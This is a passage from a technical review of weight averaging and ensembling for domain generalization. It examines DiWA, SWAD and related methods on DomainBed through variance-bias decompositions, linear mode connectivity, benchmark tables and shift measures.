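| TerraIncognita | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| DomainNet | −0.3 | +0.8 |

Only PACS and OfficeHome show a gain of more than half a point with both a random start and linear probing, and most of that gain comes from a few domains. With a random start, separate runs add 2.3 points on OfficeHome art but at most 0.5 on each of the other three OfficeHome domains. On PACS, they add 2.8 points on sketches and at most 0.4 on each of the other domains. The main diversity experiments used OfficeHome art, the OfficeHome domain where separate runs help most. With linear probing, the gain from separate runs falls to 1.0 point on OfficeHome art but is still 2.4 points on PACS sketches.

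With linear probing, DiWA scored 67.1% with five separate runs, the same as MA, which averages weights within one run. With 20 runs, DiWA scored 67.6%. The four-term formula fits this growth reasonably well. ERM scored 65.6%, so 20 runs gained 2.0 points. Scaling that gain by $0.80/0.95$ predicts a gain of 1.7 points for five runs, compared with the measured 1.5.

### How much of the variance lies within a run

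Checkpoints from one run can differ a great deal on the target domain even if they agree on the source. The strong fluctuations in Arpit and colleagues' accuracy curves on unseen domains suggest that they do. The variance account could therefore still be right, even though similar members already bring most of the gain.

In a simple model, a network's prediction deviates from the overall mean by the sum of two independent terms. One stays the same for the whole run and has variance $B$, and the other changes between checkpoints and has variance $W$. The gains in squared error are then as follows.

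| What is averaged | Gain over one checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Very many checkpoints of one run | $W$ |
| One checkpoint from each of $M$ runs | $(1-\tfrac1M)(W+B)$ |
| Very many checkpoints from each of $M$ runs | $W+(1-\tfrac1M)B$ |

If accuracy gains are proportional to these quantities, MA's gain in Ramé and colleagues' results gives $W$ directly. With a random classifier start, MA gained 2.0 points, so $W=2.0$. DiWA gained 2.2 points with 20 runs, so $W+B=2.2/0.95=2.3$. About 86% of the variance that averaging can remove would then lie within a run. With linear probing, the gains were 1.5 and 2.0 points, so the share would be about 71%. The small advantage of separate runs is therefore compatible with the variance account if most of the variance arises within runs.

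Arpit and colleagues conclude that checkpoints from one run are less functionally diverse than separate networks, because a moving average of thousands of checkpoints does not do much better than an ensemble of six ordinary networks. This is also consistent with the model, in which adding checkpoints from the same run never removes $B$.

Combining both sources of diversity gives a harder test. Arpit and colleagues did this with their ensemble of averages, which averages the predictions of six moving averages. Their results for three pretrained networks on the five DomainBed datasets were:

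| Network | ERM | Six ordinary networks | One moving average | Six moving averages | Gain of the last, predicted | Gain of the last, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| ResNeXt-50, 1 billion images | 67.7 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| RegNetY-16GF, 3.6 billion images | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The ensemble of averages beat both of its ingredients every time. The gain predicted from the two ingredients is about a point too low for all three networks, including ResNet-50. The results for the largest network also contradict the model. Six ordinary networks gained 4.1 points, which implies that $W+B$ is 4.9, yet a single moving average, which should gain only $W$, gained 5.0. This excess of 0.1 is well within the noise, but the one-point shortfall for all three networks is harder to dismiss.

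Moving averages seem to do more than reduce variance around a fixed mean. They allow better checkpoint selection and may be flatter, and they also include early checkpoints, which lie closer to the pretrained network. Arpit and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on PACS and TerraIncognita and started the average at different points. Starting near the beginning gave the best accuracy on unseen domains. Early checkpoints may lower bias on the target by keeping the average close to useful pretrained features, though they could also add bias, since Ramé and colleagues note that 100 steps are too few for a network to fit the source data. Neither the flatness account nor the variance account, as usually stated, includes a reduction in bias. However, early checkpoints also differ most from the rest, so their diversity could explain some of the gain.

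The frequency of sampling weights for the average matters much less. Arpit and colleagues found little change in accuracy between sampling at every step and sampling every 100 steps. Accuracy dropped markedly only at intervals of 1,000 steps, and only on TerraIncognita. Neighbouring checkpoints are so alike that leaving most of them out barely affects accuracy.

### When the members lie too far apart

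A prediction ensemble can use any kind of diversity, but a weight average cannot. Suppose a small network computes

$$f(x)=a_1\max(0,w_1x)+a_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail to preserve their output even when their predictions are identical. The ReLU network $f(x)=a_1\max(0,w_1x)+a_2\max(0,w_2x)$ with $w_1=a_1=1$ and $w_2=a_2=-1$ outputs $x$ for every input. Swapping its two hidden units gives a second network with the same output. But every weight in the average of the two networks is zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

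Ramé and colleagues therefore require linear mode connectivity. Two networks with weights $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ have this property if the error stays low at every point

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

The two small networks above fail the test because the error peaks halfway between them. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang reported in 2020 that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually pass. With shared starting weights, each hidden unit begins in the same role in every run, and moderate fine-tuning does not change that role much.

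Connectivity is a weaker condition than the small distances that the locality term assumes. An average of 20 networks lies in the middle of all of them rather than on a line between two, so low error along the line between every pair does not guarantee low error at the average. The error along a line may also be low on source images but high in places on the target.

Ramé and colleagues relaxed DiWA's two restrictions one at a time on OfficeHome art and found the same pattern with 60 runs as the one already described for 20.

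| Members | DiWA, 20 runs | Ensemble, 20 runs | DiWA, 60 runs | Ensemble, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared classifier start, moderate hyperparameters | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| Different classifier starts | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Extreme hyperparameters | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

Giving each run its own random classifier raised the ensemble's accuracy by 1.4 points with 20 runs and by 2.0 with 60. This is some of the best evidence that diversity itself causes part of the gain, because the training method did not change and there is little reason to expect a different random classifier to make single networks better or flatter. The standard deviations with 20 runs were at most 0.3 points. But the evidence covers only one target domain.

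The same change cost DiWA 2.3 points with 20 runs. A short calculation suggests why. A network's score for a class is the product of the class's classifier weights $v$ and the image's features $\phi$. Suppose that averaging the rest of two networks' weights simply averages their features. The ensemble's score then exceeds the weight average's score by

$$\tfrac14\,(v_1-v_2)^\top(\phi_1-\phi_2).$$

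With a shared start, $v_1$ and $v_2$ stay close and the difference is small. With different starts, each network's features adapt to its own classifier. For the correct class, $\phi_1$ fits $v_1$ better than $v_2$, and $\phi_2$ fits $v_2$ better, so the expression tends to be positive. The weight average pairs each classifier with the other network's features and loses part of the correct class's score.

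Extreme hyperparameters hurt both DiWA and the ensemble, but they hurt DiWA far more. The extreme learning rates go up to about 0.0003, six times the highest moderate value. Some of these settings produce poor networks, which explains the ensemble's lower accuracy. In a separate test with pairs of networks, Ramé and colleagues found that a larger difference in learning rate made the two networks more diverse, but when the difference was too large, averaging their weights worked less well than ensembling them.

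So diversity and weight averaging conflict beyond a certain point. With 60 runs, the ensemble of networks with different classifiers has the best result in the table, 68.5%. It beats DiWA's best by 0.8 points but needs 60 forward passes per image. As a compromise, Ramé and colleagues suggest averaging weights among runs that share a start and then ensembling several such averages with different starts.

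### The LabelMe domain

Weight averaging can hurt performance even when the runs use moderate hyperparameters and share a starting point. When the target was LabelMe, one of the four photo collections in VLCS, Ramé and colleagues' runs scored as follows.

| Method | Random classifier start | Linear-probed start |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Prediction ensemble, 20 runs | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| MA | 63.5 | 62.9 |
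| DiWA, greedy selection | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| DiWA, 5 runs | – | 63.8 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 63.4 | 62.8 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The ensemble scored above ERM, and every weight average scored below ERM. With linear probing, DiWA's accuracy also dropped as it averaged more runs, to 2.0 points below ERM with all 60. Standard deviations are between 0.1 and 0.5 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Cha and colleagues' SWAD scored 63.3% on this domain, a point below the published ERM result. The averages over VLCS don't show this problem because DiWA does better than ERM on the other three collections.

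Neither account predicted this. Under the variance account, averaging predictions should help, and it did, so the loss must come from the locality term, which the theory allows to be positive or negative. With 20 linear-probed runs, DiWA scored 2.1 points below the ensemble on LabelMe, but with a random start it scored 1.2 points above the ensemble on OfficeHome art. Finding that the weight average behaves like an ensemble on one domain is therefore weak evidence that it will do so on another.

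The locality term does not explain the trend with $M$ very well either. To second order, both the gain from averaging and the locality term are proportional to $1-1/M$, so going from 5 to 20 runs should increase the net loss by about a fifth. The measured loss relative to ERM instead grew from 0.6 to 1.6 points, although the five-run figure is uncertain by half a point.

The flatness account does not explain the LabelMe result any better. Under that account, averages should be flatter than single checkpoints, and flatter networks should lose less accuracy on a new domain. The account could still hold if the low-loss region for LabelMe lies away from the centre of the source region, but nothing measured on the source domains would have revealed this.

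This would have been hard to predict from validation data. Arpit and colleagues computed the rank correlation between source and target accuracy during training. Averaging raised this correlation on most domains but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.02 on LabelMe. The ensemble of averages had a correlation of 0.38 on LabelMe, compared with 0.05 for the ensemble of ordinary networks.

LabelMe may not be the only such case. On one of TerraIncognita's camera locations, ERM with a randomly initialized classifier scored 56.3%, the ensemble 56.4% and DiWA 52.2%. But ERM's standard deviation there was 2.9 points, so its score may have been high by chance.

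### Can one larger network replace the ensemble?

A different objection is that diverse ensembles do well on shifted data, but their diversity gives them no special advantage there. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with larger single networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The study used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 existing ImageNet networks, and trained more to form ensembles of four. The shifted data were newly collected versions of the test sets, images of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images.

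Their main test relies on earlier studies, which found that when many single networks are plotted by accuracy on ordinary and on shifted test data, the points lie close to a straight line. A method has *effective robustness* if it lands above that line, meaning that it does better on shifted data than its accuracy on ordinary data predicts. The ensembles did not land above the line, and separate trend lines for ensembles and single networks had coefficients within 1% of each other. The result was the same with cross-entropy and the Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed architectures, even though these were more diverse.

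Abe and colleagues also asked whether ensembles and larger networks improve predictions on the same images. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. The two methods' improvements over a single ResNet-18 on individual images had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new version. The correlation between two ensembles of equal quality would be about as high.

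Ensemble members did disagree more on shifted images, as measured by their variance, but single networks were also less certain about those images, spreading their probability over more classes. The variance was nearly the same on ordinary and shifted images when single networks were equally uncertain about them. The shift therefore raised disagreement by making more images hard.

These results do not refute the formula behind the variance account. Abe and colleagues prove that, for the Brier score, the ensemble's gain over its average member equals the variance among members, and they agree that diversity improves performance on shifted data in this sense. They reject the further claim that a diverse ensemble handles shift better than an equally good single network. Their results also do not show how the larger network improves. It may vary less from one training run to the next, in which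 case both methods would reduce variance and so would help on the same images.

The result also may not carry over to DomainBed. Effective robustness is measured against a line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, and DomainBed seems to lack a tight one. Arpit and colleagues found that source accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly across separate runs on PACS and TerraIncognita, and Vedantam and colleagues found that networks with equal source accuracy often differed widely on the target. Without a tight line, it is hard to say which methods lie above it. Abe and colleagues also did not test weight averages, and none of their shifts is as large as the one from photos to sketches.

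DomainBed results support part of the challenge. A single ResNeXt-50 with better pretraining scored 67.7%, almost as much as six averaged runs of ResNet-50 (68.0%), and a single RegNetY scored 70.6%. But averaging helped better networks more in Arpit and colleagues' experiments, whereas it should help them less if they already provided the same benefit. The evidence is mixed, since DiWA's gain shrank to 1.2 points in the later study by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, which had a stronger ERM baseline.

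### Predicting which networks will average well

Measuring ratio-error on the target domain requires target labels, so it can't guide the choice of members in advance. Several studies from 2026 try to predict whether a merge will succeed, but most of them merge networks trained on different tasks and want the result to keep every skill, whereas DiWA's members all learn the same task and differ only in their errors.

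*Demystifying Mergeability* (January 2026) tests five merging methods and two vision transformers on 190 pairs drawn from 20 tasks. It predicts the outcome of merging from properties of the networks' activations and gradients, which requires a small set of calibration images. A linear predictor did better than a small neural network. The study considers only pairs and describes extending the work to larger sets as a significant challenge.

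*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) addresses that step for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a large model to a task. Its predictor, a set of decision trees, labels a pair as safe to merge if the expected retention score is at least 0.6 and neither adapter is expected to lose more than 0.15. Three adapters can conflict even when every pair looks safe, so a second component evaluates the whole set. The same problem applies to weight averages on DomainBed, since connectivity between pairs of models does not guarantee that the average of the whole set performs well.

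*Will it Merge?* (2026), which also studies adapters, finds that how well an adapter's knowledge survives merging depends mostly on the adapter itself, not on what it is merged with. A key predictor was how well the base model already performed on the adapter's training data, which again points to the importance of the pretrained network. This does not fit well with diversity as the main criterion, since diversity is a property of the whole set of members. It is still compatible with larger gains from diverse members, because keeping a skill and cancelling errors are different goals.

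*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) is the closest work to averaging on unseen domains. It starts from CLIP and two versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and tests on difficult photos, artistic renditions and sketches.

| Network | ImageNet | Mean of the three shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuned, first version | 78.2 | 41.3 |
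| Fine-tuned, second version | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Plain average of the two | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | 79.7 | 48.9 |

The plain average scored about two points higher than its members on the shifted sets. Model Stock, an earlier method that also moves the average towards the original CLIP weights, gained more than seven points. For these networks, the distance from the pretrained weights mattered more than how far two members could cancel each other's errors.

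Buades and Lisani's own method tries steps towards and away from the original weights and keeps those that improve validation accuracy. When the validation images came only from ImageNet, the selected network scored 47.5% on the shifted sets, below Model Stock. The method can also use labelled images from a shifted set, but no such images are available in domain generalization.

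## Which kinds of shift averaging can help with

The variance account predicts when averaging works. According to Ramé and colleagues, averaging helps under covariate shift, where the images change, because variance then dominates the error. It fails under correlation shift, where the relation between images and labels changes, because bias then dominates and averaging cannot reduce bias. SWAD's theorem yields no comparable prediction because it assumes one labelling function for all domains.

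The step from photos to sketches is a typical covariate shift. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the NICO photo set as an example of correlation shift. One training domain has 400 animals on grass and 10 on snow, while the test domain has 10 on grass and 90 on snow. Vehicles follow the opposite pattern, so a network that has learned to associate grass with animals does badly in the test.

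### What the bias consists of

The first half of the argument is Proposition 2 of the DiWA paper, which splits the bias on the target domain. Suppose labels contain no noise, so that an image $x$ has one correct label $y_S(x)$ in the source domains and one correct label $y_T(x)$ in the target. Let $\bar f(x)$ again be the mean prediction over training runs. For images that can occur in both domains,

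$$y_T-\bar f=(y_T-y_S)+(y_S-\bar f).$$

The second bracket is the bias on the source domains. Ramé and colleagues assume that it never exceeds a small number $\epsilon$, which is reasonable for a large network trained on plenty of representative data. After squaring, every term that contains this bracket is small. Images that cannot occur in the source domains need a separate term, because nothing is known about $\bar f$ there. The result is

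$$\text{bias}^2=\underbrace{\int_{\text{shared}}(y_T-y_S)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{correlation shift}}+\underbrace{\int_{\text{new}}(y_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{support mismatch}}+O(\epsilon),$$

where $p_T$ is the density of target images.

Support mismatch weakens the prediction because it is part of the bias but comes from new kinds of image. Covariate shift can therefore raise bias as well as variance. Photos and sketches, for example, share almost no images, so the first integral is close to zero and the second covers the whole target domain. The proposition then only restates the definition of bias. Pretraining may reduce this error by giving a photo and a sketch of a horse similar features, but averaging does not. A covariate shift therefore doesn't guarantee that variance is the larger part of the error, or that averaging helps. On LabelMe, every weight average scored below ERM.

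The correlation term is also narrower than its name suggests. It is zero unless the same image has different correct labels in the two domains, and a photo of a dog on snow is correctly labelled "dog" in any domain. Ye and colleagues assume one labelling rule for all domains, which makes this term zero. They instead measure correlation shift over features, for example by how often grass appears with animals. The error caused by misleading grass in NICO is therefore correlation shift if the images are described by such features, but mostly support mismatch if they are described by their pixels.

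Averaging can still reduce error when bias dominates, because its gain in the four-term formula does not depend on the bias. A large bias only makes that gain a smaller share of the total error.

### Variance and distance from the source images

Proposition 3 covers the other half of the argument, that variance grows with covariate shift. Ramé and colleagues treat the network as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. This is a reasonable model for very wide networks. A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two images by how strongly a training step on one changes the prediction on the other. Given $n$ source training images $X$, the variance of a Gaussian process at image $x$ is

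$$\mathrm{var}(x)=K(x,x)-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x).$$

The first term is the variance before the process has seen any data, and the second is the part that the training images remove.

The matrix inverse is hard to interpret in general, so the proposition adds an assumption. Every training image has the same similarity to itself, $\lambda_S$, and any two different training images have a similarity of at most $\epsilon$, which is much smaller. The matrix is then nearly $\lambda_S$ times the identity, which gives

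$$\mathrm{var}(x)\approx K(x,x)-\frac1{\lambda_S}\sum_{i=1}^nK(x,x_i)^2 .$$

An image that resembles no training image keeps its full variance. Averaging over the target images and rewriting the similarities as a distance gives Proposition 3:

$$\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{var}]=\frac{n}{2\lambda_S}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2+\lambda_T-\frac{n}{2\lambda_S}\,\beta_T+O(\epsilon).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between the source and target images, based here on the squared kernel. It is large if images resemble others in their own domain more than they resemble images in the other domain. For target images, $\lambda_T$ is the mean similarity of an image to itself, and $\beta_T$ is the mean squared similarity between different images.

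For a fixed target domain, the variance falls as the source images get closer to it. The proposition does not imply that the more distant of two targets has the higher variance, because $\beta_T$ also differs between targets. If neither cartoons nor sketches resemble the training photos at all, the variance is $\lambda_T$ for both, even if one has a much larger MMD.

If no two source images resemble each other, as the proof assumes, a new source image presumably resembles none of the training images either, so it too keeps almost its full variance. The proof's bound on the error of the approximate inverse requires $n\epsilon$ to be small compared with $\lambda_S$. With the 6,000 training images of PACS, training could then lower the variance on a new source image by less than one part in 6,000. The variance would be nearly as high on a new source photo as on a sketch from the unseen domain,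 so it could hardly grow under shift.

Ramé and colleagues sketch a more realistic version in which similar training images form blocks. This version gives an upper bound on the variance, and they leave the rigorous proof to future work. But an upper bound cannot show that the variance on unseen domains is large.

### The variance of runs that share a start

All of DiWA's runs start from the same weights, so Proposition 3 holds the initialization and the source images fixed. But under those conditions, the Gaussian-process formula is wrong for networks trained by gradient descent.

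A very wide network is approximately linear in its weights near the starting point $\theta_0$:

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\phi(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad K(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x').$$

Each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights along the vectors $\phi(x_i)$ of the training images in the batch. If training under squared error continues until the network fits all labels $y$ exactly, only one combination of these vectors is possible, and the trained network is

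$$f(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

Batch order and learning rate do not appear. With a fixed start, $f_0$ is the same in every run, so every run ends in the same function and the variance is zero on all images. The Gaussian-process formula comes out if $f_0$ is instead random, with covariance $K$. It describes differences between random starts, which DiWA avoids. (Even with random starts, the covariance of $f_0$ is generally not $K$ when all layers are trained.)

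Real runs do not all fit the labels exactly, because they stop at different times. Suppose there is one training image, each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, and a target image has similarity $s$ to the training image. A run that changes the prediction on the training image by $c$ changes the prediction on the target image by $sc$. If $c$ has a variance of 0.04 between runs, the two formulas give:

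| Similarity $s$ | Gaussian process, $1-s^2$ | Shared start, $0.04\,s^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When all runs share an initialization, the variance between their predictions falls as test images get further from the training data, whereas Proposition 3 implies that it rises. Training does not change the prediction for an image unrelated to all training images, so every run makes the same prediction for it.

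Variance may still be high on DomainBed's unseen domains. ResNet-50 is not linear in its weights, and DiWA uses Adam, weight decay, dropout and image augmentation, each of which breaks the simple rule. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks with similar accuracy on familiar data can behave differently under shift. The claim that variance grows therefore rests on such observations rather than on the proposition.

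The observations also extend beyond covariate shift. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues' 50 BERT runs differed greatly on HANS, which is closer to a correlation shift because it contains misleading cues.

### How much of each shift the datasets contain

Ramé and colleagues rely on OoD-Bench for the claim that covariate shift dominates in DomainBed's photo and drawing datasets. To measure the shifts, Ye and colleagues train a ResNet-18 to tell source images from target images, given the label. They then estimate how the eight features it learns are distributed in each domain. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of feature values $z$ in the source and the target, their two measures are

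$$D_{\rm div}=\frac12\int_{\text{unshared}}|p-q|\,dz,\qquad D_{\rm cor}=\frac12\int_{\text{shared}}\sqrt{pq}\,\sum_y|p(y|z)-q(y|z)|\,dz .$$

The first measure covers feature values that occur in only one domain. The second covers values that occur in both and measures how much the label probabilities for those values differ between the domains. Both lie between 0 and 1 in theory.

If variance grows with covariate shift and averaging removes that variance, gains might be larger on datasets with larger $D_{\rm div}$. The table lists the measurements alongside the gains over matched ERM baselines, in percentage points. The ensemble has 20 members with a randomly initialized classifier.

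| Dataset | Covariate shift, $D_{\rm div}$ | Correlation shift, $D_{\rm cor}$ | SWAD's gain | Ensemble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

No such pattern appears. The ensemble gained slightly more on the two datasets with less covariate shift. Four datasets are too few to refute the prediction, and Ye and colleagues warn that their measures do not show how difficult a dataset is. VLCS is missing because they report no measurement for it, although they describe it as a case of covariate shift.

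The measure also fits the variance account less well than it seems to. $D_{\rm div}$ counts only features that the domains do not share, and under Proposition 2 the error from unshared inputs is part of the bias. The PACS value of 0.81 therefore indicates support mismatch as much as high variance.

Misleading relations can exist even when the estimated correlation shift is 0.00. The ResNet-18 learns whichever features best separate the domains. If drawing style separates them completely, the domains share hardly any feature values on which to compare labels. The estimation counts a feature value towards covariate shift if its density in either domain is below $10^{-12}$, and towards correlation shift if both densities are above 0.0005, so values in between count towards neither. Some estimates are also very noisy. For a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the estimated covariate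 shift was 1.07 with a standard error of 0.80, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

The benchmark results in OoD-Bench make it plausible that a method could help with only one kind of shift. OoD-Bench tested 16 training methods, but no averaging methods. None of the 16 consistently beat ERM on both correlation-shift and covariate-shift datasets. VREx and GroupDRO, the two that ranked above ERM under correlation shift, ranked below it under covariate shift.

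### Averaging on coloured digits

Ramé and colleagues tested the second half of their prediction on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured red or green. Ye and colleagues measured a correlation shift of 0.55 and no covariate shift in this dataset. Colour correlates strongly with class in two of the three domains (+90% and +80%), and the correlation is reversed in the third (−90%). The table gives accuracy with each domain as the target. In the last column, the experimenters chose models using data from the target domain, which domain generalization does not allow.

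| Method | +90% | +80% | −90% | −90%, chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| MA | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Prediction ensemble, 20 runs | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| DiWA, greedy selection | 71.3 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

Averaging brought no real gain in any column. With the reversed domain as the target, the networks apparently classify by colour, which gives the right label for about one image in ten. Nearly all of them then make the same errors, so averaging has little to cancel. This agrees with the variance account, but averaging fails to help because the networks rarely disagree, not because of the high bias itself.

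The losses on the +90% domain have a different cause. DiWA scored 2.4 points below ERM there, whereas the ensemble of the same 20 runs scored only 0.5 below. Most of DiWA's loss therefore comes from averaging weights instead of predictions, an effect covered by the locality term. The experiment changed the network as well as the kind of shift. It used a small convolutional network designed for digits, presumably without the ImageNet pretraining that helps keep DiWA's members compatible.

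The ensemble's results are the cleaner evidence, and they support the prediction for one artificial dataset with two classes and a single misleading feature. Methods designed for correlation shift also did not solve this problem without target data for model selection. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, reached 58.5% accuracy on the reversed domain when the model was selected on target data, but only 10.2% when it was selected on source data.

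### Members that are misled in different ways

However, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that averaging lowers the error when different members rely on different misleading features. In their example, the three classes in the training data are black dogs on a floor, cows with dotted fur on grass, and camels with brown fur on sand. One network uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur.

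The test image shows a dog with brown fur on grass. The grass misleads the first network and the fur misleads the second, but their average classifies the image correctly.

| Network | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks give the class "dog" some support because of the animal's shape. Each gives more support to a wrong class, but the two wrong classes are different, so averaging halves the support for each.

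In the shift model of Lin and colleagues, each spurious feature matches the true class with probability $1-p$ and otherwise points to one of the three classes at random. With the scores above, a single network that uses one spurious feature, either background or fur, is wrong whenever that feature points to a wrong class, which has probability $2p/3$. If the two features vary independently, the average is wrong only when both point to the same wrong class, which has probability $2p^2/9$.

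| $p$ | Error of one network | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 67% | 22% |

At $p=1$, background and fur contain no information about the class, and averaging still removes two thirds of the errors.

This is consistent with the decomposition. If we treat the scores as predictions and suppose each training run picks background or fur with equal probability, either network has a squared error of $0.6^2+0.6^2=0.72$ for the brown dog on grass. The mean prediction is the average in the table, so the squared bias is $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.3^2=0.54$ and the variance is 0.18. Averaging one network of each kind removes all of the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. Bias makes up three quarters of the original error, yet the predicted class changes from wrong to right. This contradicts the claim that averaging fails whenever bias dominates.

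Whether it also contradicts the claim that averaging leaves bias unchanged depends on the members. If the first network always uses background and the second always uses fur, neither varies between runs. Each then has a squared bias of 0.72, and averaging the two networks lowers the squared bias to 0.54. The claim requires identically distributed members, as in DiWA. WiSE-FT, the method that Lin and colleagues studied, averages the weights of the original CLIP and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. These two models do not come from the same distribution of training runs.

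Lin and colleagues found that, on all five ImageNet variants they tested, WiSE-FT correctly classified a substantial share of the images that both original networks got wrong. For artistic renditions and difficult photos, this share was larger than WiSE-FT's overall gain over the better of the two networks, so averaging must also have turned some correct predictions into wrong ones. Visualizations indicated that the two networks relied on different features. The count of corrected images is weaker evidence for the explanation, because there are many reasons why two networks might rank the right class second and favour different wrong ones. Lin and colleagues therefore also built MultiColorMNIST, a digit dataset with several misleading features. They report that single networks trained on it used different features and that ensembles of them did better under shift.

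ColoredMNIST does not meet two conditions of the argument. It has only one misleading feature, so the averaged models cannot spread their reliance over several. The link between colour and label is also reversed in the third domain, whereas in the shift model a spurious feature becomes uninformative at worst. Averaging would not help at all if background and fur both indicated the same wrong class on every image.

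The members must also be about equally confident. If the second network's scores in the dog example were three times as large, the average would be 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.9 for camel, and the prediction would wrongly be camel. Lin and colleagues found this imbalance in WiSE-FT, where the fine-tuned network was far too confident on shifted images. When they fine-tuned with mixup and label smoothing, which both discourage overconfidence, WiSE-FT improved by about 1.9 points on average over the five variants. The gain fits their explanation, though the same techniques may also have improved the fine-tuned network in other ways.

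### Photos with misleading features

A test on ordinary photos is also evidence against a strict division by type of shift. Cha and colleagues report that SWAD raised accuracy from 8.7% to 11.8% on the ImageNet background challenge, which places objects in front of misleading backgrounds. The 3.1-point gain is about as large as SWAD's average gain on DomainBed, but it removes only 3% of the errors. On PACS, the 3.9-point gain over the matched baseline removes about a quarter. When bias is very large, the decomposition allows averaging to give its usual gain while most of the error remains. Flatter weights could also explain the result. The pasted backgrounds also make the images unfamiliar, so the test is not a pure correlation shift.

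Artistic renditions of ImageNet objects are a less certain case. Ye and colleagues measured more correlation shift (0.21) than covariate shift (0.06) in them, but SWAD gained 2.1 points. In 2026, Buades and Lisani's plain average of two fine-tuned CLIP networks beat its members by about two points across renditions, sketches and difficult photos. The rendition results contradict the prediction if the shift measurements are taken at face value. However, the same method found a covariate shift of 0.81 and no correlation shift in PACS, which also contains paintings, cartoons and sketches. Because the method classifies similar changes of style differently, its measurements are a poor basis for deciding which kind of shift averaging helped with.

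A 2025 comparison by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fits the prediction better. DiWA gained nothing in it on DomainNet, the only one of the four measured photo and drawing datasets with any correlation shift. However, that shift was just 0.08, and Ramé and colleagues found that DiWA gained 2.0 and 3.1 points on DomainNet over their own, weaker ERM baselines. The strength of the baseline may explain the difference between the two results better than the kind of shift does.
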